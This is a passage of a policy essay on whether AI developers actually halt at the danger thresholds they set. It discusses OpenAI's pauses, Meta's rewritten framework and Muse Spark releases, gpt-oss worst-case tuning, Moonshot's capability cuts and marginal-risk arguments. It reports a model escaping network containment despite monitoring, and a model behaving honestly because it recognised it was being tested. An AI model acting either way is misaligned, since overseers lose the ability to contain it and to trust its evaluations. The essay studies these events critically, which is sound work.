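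IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the report's explanation that OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, relied on the assumptions that the model was cut off from the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that got through. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions. The immediate trigger for the pause was therefore this incident, and OpenAI did not say that the model had crossed a capability threshold.

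A failed assumption can still serve as a kind of threshold. "The model cannot reach the internet" is far easier to check than "the model gives significant help to an attacker", and one clear counterexample refutes it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this is not yet a firm commitment to stop whenever an assumption fails.

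OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to the company. It ended the pause on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

| Case | Line set in advance | Safeguards added | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Biological threshold, possibly reached | Yes, under a security standard narrowed days earlier | None |
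| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI research threshold, hard to rule out | A sabotage report | None; Anthropic replaced the threshold |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Critical hacking threshold, possibly reached | Yes | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run and parts of Astra |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No capability threshold; an assumption about containment failed | Yes | Until 1 October, for its most capable models |

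Both companies have therefore kept their promises to add safeguards, even when they were unsure that a model had reached the threshold. There is much less evidence that they will stop. OpenAI has paused twice, but only for days or weeks and mainly after something had gone wrong. The August pause was not fully effective, since another model escaped the following month.

These pauses are a limited guide for developers of open weights. OpenAI could wait for an incident because the models were running on its own machines, where it could still stop them. A developer that publishes weights has to act on tests before release, and Anthropic found those tests too ambiguous to support a halt.

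### Whether an outsider could tell

Risk Reports were supposed to make up for the lost pause commitment by showing the public how Anthropic judges its models. But they depend heavily on the company's word, because Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. It has redacted the report significantly. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a model is "highly capable", a very high bar. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will be "grading its own homework" until stronger outside reviewers exist.

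In October 2026 METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in an Anthropic Risk Report. This is the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions where it could do great damage. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it based that guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

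This is a problem for anyone who hopes outsiders can enforce a danger threshold. If the risk is low mostly because the models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve, and METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. So expert reviewers could agree with a company that it was below the threshold but be unable to promise that they would notice when the company crossed it.

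METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report alone would have trusted the monitoring too much.

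## What did Meta do when its model reached the risk level it had set?

In 2026 Meta had to decide whether test results alone justified withholding a model's weights. Its testers judged the model, Muse Spark, likely to be "high" risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta's 2025 policy marked that level "Do not release". The company replaced the policy on 7 April 2026, launched Muse Spark as a closed model the next day, and published the weights of a later version in October.

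### The policy before and after

In both versions of the policy, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, it writes threat scenarios describing how someone might cause it, and it rates a model by how much it would help. The table compares the 2025 text with the April 2026 version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

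| Level | Test in 2025 | Measure in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | The same if deployed, or further development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
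| Moderate | No significant uplift | Release | Could not substantially contribute | Deploy |

Meta's 2025 policy was more flexible than its labels, so the change was less than the complete reversal they suggest. Next to "Do not release", Meta told its staff to reduce the risk to moderate, and it could release a model rated moderate. The order to stop development was also conditional. It lapsed once Meta found adequate mitigations. If Meta found that other obstacles still stood between the threat scenario and the catastrophe, it would add new scenarios to the policy and rate the model again. The first version of the policy therefore already had a procedure for changing the danger threshold after a model had reached it.

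The 2026 labels mainly change the default. Previously, a high-risk model stayed inside the company unless someone showed that the risk had come down. Now the expected result is deployment, provided Meta has defined, implemented and validated enough safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate. Both rules can lead to the same decision, but staff working towards a launch date may find it easier to approve deployment under the new one.

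The new wording for the critical level is also looser in substance. In its summary table, Meta allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it does not define. Elsewhere in the document, it requires the risk to be reduced to moderate or lower, which is much stricter.

### Which changes are stricter

In its change log, Meta presents "substantially contribute" as the new main standard for both the high and critical levels, in place of "uniquely enable". A model contributes substantially to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor". The new test is easier to meet, so more models should meet it. But the old test at the high level was significant uplift, which is not obviously harder to meet than a substantial contribution. The clearest tightening is at the critical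 level, where danger during development is now enough for a model to qualify.

The definition of a frontier model matters more for open releases. The 2025 policy covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so Meta could have waited until a dangerous model fell behind the frontier and then released it without applying the policy. The 2026 version also covers any model at least as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. It separately covers any model trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations.

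Meta also changed part of its baseline. In both versions, an outcome counts only if nobody can achieve it with existing tools, but in 2026 Meta added "without access to general-purpose AI". Meta therefore can't excuse a model by arguing that a rival's model already gives the same help. However, its glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so a model might show little uplift in such a study and still contribute substantially under the rule.

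Meta's 2025 cybersecurity scenario was an automated break-in at a company that followed the best security practices and kept all its software up to date. In the 2026 scenario, the target needs only typical security, but the attack has to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The 2026 policy also covers loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

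For hacking, Meta set a numerical threshold that an outsider could in principle check. Testing begins with simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. If the model scores below 75% in every category when given ten attempts at each exercise, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. The rule is cautious because a model that succeeds on only 13% of its attempts has about a 75% chance of solving an exercise at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.87¹⁰).

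The number for biological refusals is much less cautious. Meta gives an illustrative example using BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. To be released, a model above moderate risk would have to respond safely to at least 80% of these questions, or 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions when testers use these tricks and still meet this criterion. Meta says it may require more where the model or its deployment increases the risk.

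The policy also now names who decides, which improves on the unnamed "leadership team" of 2025. Either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the officer, can approve a deployment. But the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the lab that builds the models, so he has an interest in releasing them. Employees can report breaches anonymously and Meta promises to protect them, but the reports go to Wang and the director as well as to the company's internal governance staff.

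### One day before the launch

Meta dated the new policy 7 April 2026 and announced Muse Spark the next day. Anthropic had similarly narrowed a security standard shortly before launching the first model that had to meet it. Meta's old policy probably did not forbid the launch, since Meta could have argued that its safeguards reduced the model's risk from high to moderate. But it would have had to make that argument despite a label that read "Do not release".

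Under both versions of the policy, the test was whether the safeguards were sufficient for the planned form of deployment. Neither version required Meta to keep the weights of a high-risk model closed. A hosted model can pass the test while an open release of the same model fails it, which is a sensible distinction. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights therefore does not, by itself, show that the policy forced it to.

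### From Muse Spark to Glimmer

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, formed less than a year earlier. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg wrote on the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, so he did not present the closed launch as the end of openness at Meta.

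Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* sets out the evidence behind the decision to launch Muse Spark. Meta attributed the model's refusals in chemistry and biology to filtering the data for the first stage of training, training the model to refuse, and adding guardrails around the finished system. Meta also found that the model lacked the autonomous ability needed for the company's hacking and loss-of-control scenarios.

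Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark close to the one Meta launched. It found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. In some cases the model reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was in a test. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, though it doesn't undermine tests of whether the model knows some biology. Meta lists evaluation awareness among the abilities that could leave it unable to judge a model's safety before deployment.

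Over the summer Meta strengthened the closed model and gave more people access to it. On 3 June it added a mode with stronger reasoning. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found the existing layers of safeguards still adequate. On 9 July the company released Muse Spark 1.1, which outside developers could build into their own products. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the testers could not rule out high risk in either chemistry and biology or cybersecurity before safeguards were applied. With safeguards in place, they put the remaining risk at moderate or lower.

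Hacking had therefore joined biology as a possible high-risk area in the same update that gave outside developers access. Giving them access is defensible if the safeguards work, because Meta could still see and block their requests. The case for releasing the model now depended heavily on those safeguards.

Meta opened a much smaller model first. On 10 August, Hugging Face (2026) announced that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. Meta had made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the page that accompanies the weights, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Muse Glimmer was a cautious choice for a first open Muse model, but it was less than a twenty-fifth of the size of the one that followed, so it could reveal little about the larger model's dangers.

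The same month, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted model, and Zuckerberg promised to open it. That promise made it harder to stop, because if later safety tests had gone badly, Meta would have had to either disappoint developers publicly or find a reason to open the model anyway.

### What Meta published in October

On 15 October Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open, which differs from the model it had withheld in April. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming tools, the released model is version 1.2 with additional safety training, meant to make it harder to misuse without the guardrails of a hosted system. It has 816 billion parameters and shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3.

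In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it tested the model under its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and found that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement does not include the model's pre-mitigation rating. Nor does Meta explain there whether the framework's thresholds changed along with its name, which is the third in 20 months.

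The claim could therefore mean different things. Closer testing might have shown that version 1.2 was below high risk even without safeguards, since in July Meta had only failed to rule out that level for version 1.1. Or the model might still have been high risk without safeguards, and Meta might have judged the safeguards strong enough for an open release. The second possibility is much harder to establish, because many of the hosted model's protections no longer apply once someone downloads it.

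| Safeguard | In the hosted model | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material filtered from training data | Limits what the model knows | Remains, but a user can train the missing material back in |
| Training to refuse | Limits what the model will answer | Remains until a user trains it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Meta controls them | The user can leave them out |
| Identity checks, rate limits and monitoring | Meta controls them | Meta cannot enforce them |

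The last row is particularly relevant to hacking. In its April policy, Meta listed rate limits, identity controls and abuse monitoring among the protections it would test on a model with dangerous cyber abilities. If Meta relied on these to lower the July model's risk to moderate, it needed other protections for the open version. Extra safety training can compensate for missing filters when an attacker only types in requests, but it is less useful against someone who retrains the model.

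Meta anticipated this attack in its April policy. For open releases, the company promised to consider adversaries who can change a model's behaviour through further training, and to train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do in an attacker's hands. This is the right test for open weights. If Meta carried it out, the results should be central to its case for publishing. Yet the October announcement refers only to "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and does not mention an attempt to retrain the model.

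The attack requires no unusual equipment. On the day of the release, the PyTorch team added support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. Developers need these tools for ordinary work, such as adapting a model to their own code, but an attacker can use them too. Meta also showed that two high-end Apple desktop computers can run the whole model. Retraining it would take far more computing power, which may deter amateurs but not a well-funded group.

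Meta also released the model's weights before publishing the full safety report it had promised. In April it had undertaken to update a model's safety report promptly if the model moved from closed deployment to an open release. Publishing the full report after the weights may satisfy that wording, and the model card gave outsiders something to examine in the meantime. But Meta cannot take the model back if a reviewer finds a serious error in the report. *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, is a converted copy that Unsloth offers for download, with instructions for running it in two commands. Meta could have published the report a few weeks before the weights, and the only drawback would have been some delay.

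### Why close the model, and why open it again?

According to secondhand accounts, Wang said that safety checks had made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang later told Bloomberg that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. The high rating in chemistry and biology makes the safety explanation plausible, as does the order of the releases. Meta opened a small model first and gave the large one extra safety training before opening it.

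But Wang also cited performance, and Meta had strong commercial reasons to keep the model closed. It had spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, the company Wang co-founded, and had hired researchers on enormous pay packages. *Life After Llama* presents the closed launch as part of an effort to build the abilities that Meta's own products need, and notes that developers who had relied on Llama were concerned. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that openness did not undercut Meta's revenue, but it may now, because Meta has offered outside developers access to its hosted models since July 2026.

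Meta had less to lose from opening version 1.2 in October than it would have had from opening Muse Spark in April, because by October it had Muse Spark 1.3 and a more advanced closed model, Muse Wonder. In the earlier model of a developer's incentives, this raised B, Meta's gain from publishing. The October licence also sets commercial terms, although many developers can use version 1.2 for free.

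The timing doesn't show whether safety or commerce was the main obstacle to opening the model. We would expect Meta to have opened it when its safeguards improved if the obstacle was safety, or when better models arrived if it was commerce, and both happened before October. Test results showing that the new safeguards survive retraining would favour the safety explanation. If the model remained highly dangerous after retraining, that would suggest something else had changed Meta's mind.

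Competition with China explains the reopening better than the closing. Wang told Bloomberg that he expects open-source AI to dominate the sector and wants it to remain centred in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome foreign adoption of its principles. So he wants to influence what others build on, which Meta can do only by publishing its models. But Chinese developers were already releasing strong open models in April, when Meta chose to stay closed, so competition alone cannot account for the change. Kitson also mentions that Europe requires less documentation for some open models, but the lighter requirements do not extend to models that pose systemic risks.

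### Zuckerberg's argument about power

Zuckerberg has another reason for openness that does not depend on these advantages. In his 2025 essay on Meta's website, *Personal Superintelligence*, he argued that everyone should have a superintelligent assistant directed towards their own goals. He contrasted this with a future in which a few organisations use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and everyone else lives on what it produces. He thought people have usually made progress by pursuing their own aspirations. On this view, concentrated control would be harmful even if the controllers were competent and meant well, because it would take away other people's ability to choose.

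Open weights support this aim in a way that a hosted assistant can't. Meta can change or withdraw a hosted model, and a government can order it to do so, as the American government did with Anthropic's models in June. Someone with a copy of the weights at home can keep using them. In October, Meta emphasized this freedom to run an advanced model on one's own desk. Critics worry that releasing weights is irreversible, but Zuckerberg sees that as part of the protection.

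The argument is harder to reconcile with Muse Wonder. Kitson reports that Zuckerberg recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta was then keeping Muse Wonder, its own most powerful model, closed and had published no performance data for it. Zuckerberg could reply that a good open model still narrows the gap between ordinary people and the leading companies, and that he has always allowed exceptions for safety. The strength of that reply depends on how far Muse Wonder is ahead of Muse Spark Open, which outsiders cannot judge without performance data.

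His argument also sets no upper limit on what Meta should publish. The more powerful AI becomes, the worse it is for a few companies to control it, so the case for openness gets stronger as the danger grows. A developer who accepts this argument needs a danger threshold that can override it, set before a particular model makes the decision urgent.

### Closing and reopening on the four tests

| Test | Withholding the weights, April 2026 | Publishing version 1.2, October 2026 |
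|---|---|---|
| Specified | Partly: Meta had defined high risk, but did not require closed weights at that level | Partly: Meta had promised safeguards suited to an open release, under a policy it then renamed |
| Recognised | Yes, before the launch | Unclear: the announcement gives no rating before safeguards |
| Honoured | Meta withheld the weights but launched a hosted model | Meta says the model met its thresholds, without showing in the announcement how |
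| Effective | Doubtful, given other open models | No halt to assess |

In April, Meta did best at recognizing the danger. Its testers identified a probable danger before the launch, and Meta deployed the model in a way that let it still monitor users and correct mistakes. Whatever its other motives, this was safer than publishing the weights at once.

The benefit of the six-month delay depends on what other developers had already released. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, which does not rule out better ones from China. If those could give similar help with weapons or hacking, withholding Muse Spark protected few people. The delay did give Meta time to add safety training, but it is unclear how much of that training a determined user could undo.

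Wang's explanation suggests a different rule from the one in Meta's framework. If Meta withholds only its most advanced technology, a model becomes eligible for release once Meta has built a better one, even if the older model is as dangerous as before. Under that rule, Muse Wonder would eventually be open too. Only the requirement to reduce its risk to moderate could prevent this, and Wang has the final say on whether Meta has met that requirement.

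## Do other open-weight developers have a fixed stopping point?

Regardless of what it did afterwards, Meta wrote down a risk level before its model reached it. Among the other developers that publish weights, OpenAI has come closest to doing the same. It tested its 2025 open model against a level in its own safety framework and against the open models already available. Moonshot defined its 2026 limit on hacking relative to rival models, so the limit changes as those models change.

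### The worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Until then, developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that these refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker will retrain it. They therefore fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable of harm as possible in biology and hacking, then tested it. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

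The fixed level was High, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers used o3 for comparison, a hosted model that OpenAI had already placed below High.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Equal or worse |
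| Other open models | Usually the best, mostly by small margins | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures | Not measured |

The hacking results were weak in absolute terms too. Every model, including o3, failed all five practice networks unless the testers gave it hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

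OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded the model did not reach High in either area, even after the hostile tuning. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish.

An open release needs this kind of test, and OpenAI published it on the day of the release. The result is a little less reassuring than "below o3" suggests. On the outside tests, which the non-profit SecureBio helped to run, the tuned model did about as well as o3. OpenAI had already begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product launched less than three weeks earlier, as High in biology, so the gap between o3 and the danger threshold may have been narrow. Wallace and colleagues also concede that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

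OpenAI's comparison with other open models exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI tuned gpt-oss for harm but left its rivals as they were. Even so, gpt-oss scored only about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 on the external tests. Two newer Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, changed the baseline while OpenAI was still measuring it, but came out too late to be included in those tests.

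### If the two yardsticks disagree

OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss reached High and whether it went much beyond what people could already download. Both answers favoured publication, so the company never had to decide which question mattered more. It might have to if a future model reached High but added little to the best open model of the day.

Wallace and colleagues give a hint of how OpenAI might then lean. They gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because nobody can intervene effectively once the weights are out. That inference is odd, since a developer that cannot undo a release has at least as much reason to care about the absolute risk as about the risk the release adds. They partly correct this near the end of the paper by urging developers to consider absolute risk as well.

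They also wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that publishing them safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users tuning a model for particular tasks. It is hard to see which safeguards could reduce the risk enough once people can run the model on their own computers. High may therefore work as a stopping point for open weights in practice, unless OpenAI invokes the exception it gave itself for cases where a rival has already released a dangerous model.

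The company's hosted models have since gone well past that level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI has also signed Microsoft's open letter in favour of open weights. Yet no entry in its list of releases from 29 September to 4 November 2026 describes an open-weight model, and gpt-oss is the latest OpenAI model on the timeline of key open releases in *Open Language Models*, which Lambert (2026) presented to a Harvard class in October. This could mean that OpenAI has decided to stop releasing open weights, prefers to sell access, or is still preparing a release.

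### Moonshot trims a model

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it cut the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

The model learned to exploit software flaws largely as a by-product of its training. Maier explains that Moonshot found this ability improved steadily as training grew, and traced the improvement to security material mixed in with general coding data and tasks. The company removed that material from two stages of training and kept the ordinary coding work. It then tested how many recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the model could turn into working attacks within three attempts, and Constantin reports the scores.

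| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which few developers do. The released model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as its predecessor. OpenAI had a similarly disappointing result in biology when it roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data and found no clear drop in the model's biology scores.

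The small cut was just large enough to keep the released model from beating DeepSeek's open model on this test, as the uncut model would have. It is impossible to say whether Moonshot intended this, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison because Moonshot has not published the test.

Refusals add little protection here. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that they got past the model's refusals within days of its release.

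Moonshot's wording also commits it to little. "Aim" is weaker than "will". The company announced the cuts a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, so it may have been thinking of regulators. Maier describes a more precise comparison, with closed models that have been public for at least three months, which is in effect a rule about delay. If the best closed models double in ability every four months on some scale, a three-month delay permits an open model with 2^(−3/4), or about 59%, of the current best closed model's ability. A year later, the rule permits one eight times as capable. The rule gives defenders three months with each new level of ability, which has some value, but it sets no level at which Moonshot must stop.

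### Amazon, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Amazon, Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models, were among the 16 companies that signed the Seoul pledge, so all three have promised to stop at thresholds of their own choosing. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the 16, but their absence does not show what rules they apply internally.

Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Its main argument for openness is that customers want control over their AI. Amazon and Mistral may not have faced a hard decision about release yet, because their models seem to be well behind the best open model. In Amazon's announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public coding test, compared with 46.2% for Ergo and 30.1% for Mistral Large 4. Coding is a rough proxy for dangerous ability, but a developer this far behind will seldom give attackers much that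 they don't already have.

Which model leads also depends on the test. On Amazon's private software-engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6%. So a company that promises not to advance the open frontier can often find a test on which someone else's model leads. The promise would be firmer if the company named the test beforehand.

DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash with more hacking ability, by Moonshot's count, than Moonshot was willing to release. Whatever rule DeepSeek follows, it allowed that.

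Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. This alone is weak evidence of caution, since a company that sells access to its best model has a commercial reason to keep it closed. Meta cited safety among its reasons for withholding Muse Spark. OpenAI and Moonshot each withheld a more dangerous version of a model and released a less dangerous one, which is a useful but not permanent precaution.

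| Test | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | Yes, the High level, though OpenAI also weighed marginal risk | Partly: a moving limit on a private test |
| Recognised | OpenAI tested a worst case before release and found the model below the line | Moonshot measured the rise in hacking ability before publishing the weights |
| Honoured | No halt was due | Moonshot changed the model and then published it |
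| Effective | No halt to assess | Doubtful, since a stronger open model was already available |

### Why withhold what everyone has?

Moonshot and OpenAI both relied on some version of marginal risk. The best-known defence of the idea is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who count closed models and older technology, such as web search, as part of what is already available.

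The main argument is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and takes a tool away from researchers and small companies.

Under this argument, people who warn of danger also need to show more than that a model "can help" an attacker. Almost any useful source of knowledge, including a chemistry textbook, helps somebody do harm, so such evidence proves very little until someone compares the model with the alternatives. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and colleagues' six steps for a complete comparison. The analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk and then the existing defences in a world without open models, gives evidence of the added risk, asks how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The fifth step is easy to overlook. A model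 might make phishing emails easier to write, for instance, yet add little harm if spam filters also stop the extra emails.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse. They gave automated detection of software flaws as an example of low risk. They also expected this assessment to change as models and defences developed. In hacking it has changed a good deal, because models can now turn flaws into working attacks.

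One difficulty is how to count closed models in the baseline. When UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, they measured the American models' full ability by switching off safeguards that are on in the public versions (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). An open model that tests as weaker than a hosted one may therefore still give an attacker something new, because the hosted model will refuse the work or its operator will notice. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in these tests.

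Wallace and colleagues took the opposite view of hosted safeguards, assuming that a skilled attacker could get round the public o3's refusals. In biology, they therefore compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse. This was a reasonable upper bound in 2025, but it is less convincing for the best-guarded models of 2026, such as Fable 5. As hosted safeguards improve, an open developer is less able to excuse a release by pointing to what closed models can do.

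### Ten releases, each within the rules

The most serious objection to a marginal standard is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores at most 5% higher, on some agreed scale of dangerous ability, than the best open model already available, which starts at 100. If ten developers in turn each use the full allowance, all of them comply with the rule, but their increases compound. The best open model scores 100 × 1.05ⁿ after n releases, or about 163 after ten.

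| Releases so far | Best open model (start = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 105 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 8 | 148 |
| 9 | 155 |
| 10 | 163 |

The total rise is 63%. If real danger began at 150, the ninth release would cross that line, and the rule would not distinguish it from the first. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could carry the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements".

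Ten releases need not take long. Lambert's timeline lists ten key open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, although some did not advance the open frontier. Actual steps between releases can also be much bigger than 5%. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into attacks. GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for hacking a month earlier, had scored 24%. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours.

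A 5% rule that used open models as the baseline would have blocked Kimi K3, which scored a third higher than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 would have passed easily if the baseline had been leading American models. On ExploitBench, those models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The result would have depended on the baseline, which developers generally choose themselves.

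A developer that compares its models only with closed ones also has a rising limit on what it can release, even if no other open developer publishes anything, because closed models are improving too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly tested model scored zero on one of its hacking tests at the end of 2025. Closed models then began to succeed, and Irregular sees open models advancing quickly along the same path.

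This objection applies less to Kapoor and colleagues than to the companies. Their steps start from the risk in a world without open models, so earlier open releases can't justify later ones. A developer could go further and fix the baseline at a date. If it compared every model with the tools of January 2025 and allowed a total rise of 20%, the first three 5% steps in the example would pass and the fourth, at 122, would fail. Meta's 2026 policy includes a partly similar test, which considers what people could achieve without general-purpose AI. But a fixed baseline will eventually require a developer to withhold a model that is no more dangerous than those its rivals have published, which defenders of marginal risk consider pointless.

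### What one refusal would buy

They have a good case if only one developer refuses to release a model. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, an attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which did better on Moonshot's own test. For hacking, keeping K3.1 Pro closed might not have delayed attackers at all.

A refusal by Moonshot would have gained some time on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a broad index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models, at a level closed models had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had refused and Amazon had been the next to catch up, an open model this capable would have arrived about 84 days, or roughly 12 weeks,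 later. Another Chinese developer might have caught up sooner.

Other measures put open models somewhat further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, partly because they cover different abilities and dates.

| Source | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
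| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted its figure to METR's data, and cites a similar average of four months from the research group Epoch AI. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the hacking estimate comes from Epoch's own index. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. All these lags start from public releases, so the closed developers may have had the same abilities in private even earlier.

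A 12-week head start would help defenders find software flaws, as the one with Mythos Preview did, but it would do much less for biological defences.

All this assumes the other developers keep publishing weights. If Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Amazon all stopped at the same level, the best open model would not improve beyond it, but none of them has much reason to stop first.

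## Can law or outside parties make a developer stop?

A law could make every open developer stop at the same danger level, so none would have to stop before the others. It could also let someone who gains nothing from publication control the penalty, which a developer's own promise seldom does. Since 2024, legislators and officials in Europe, the United States and China have written or drafted several rules for powerful models. Most require a developer to explain its decisions, but very few let anyone else block the release of the weights.

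### Where Europe's exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, but exempts developers of genuinely open-source models from some paperwork, mainly technical documentation. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's 2026 policy.

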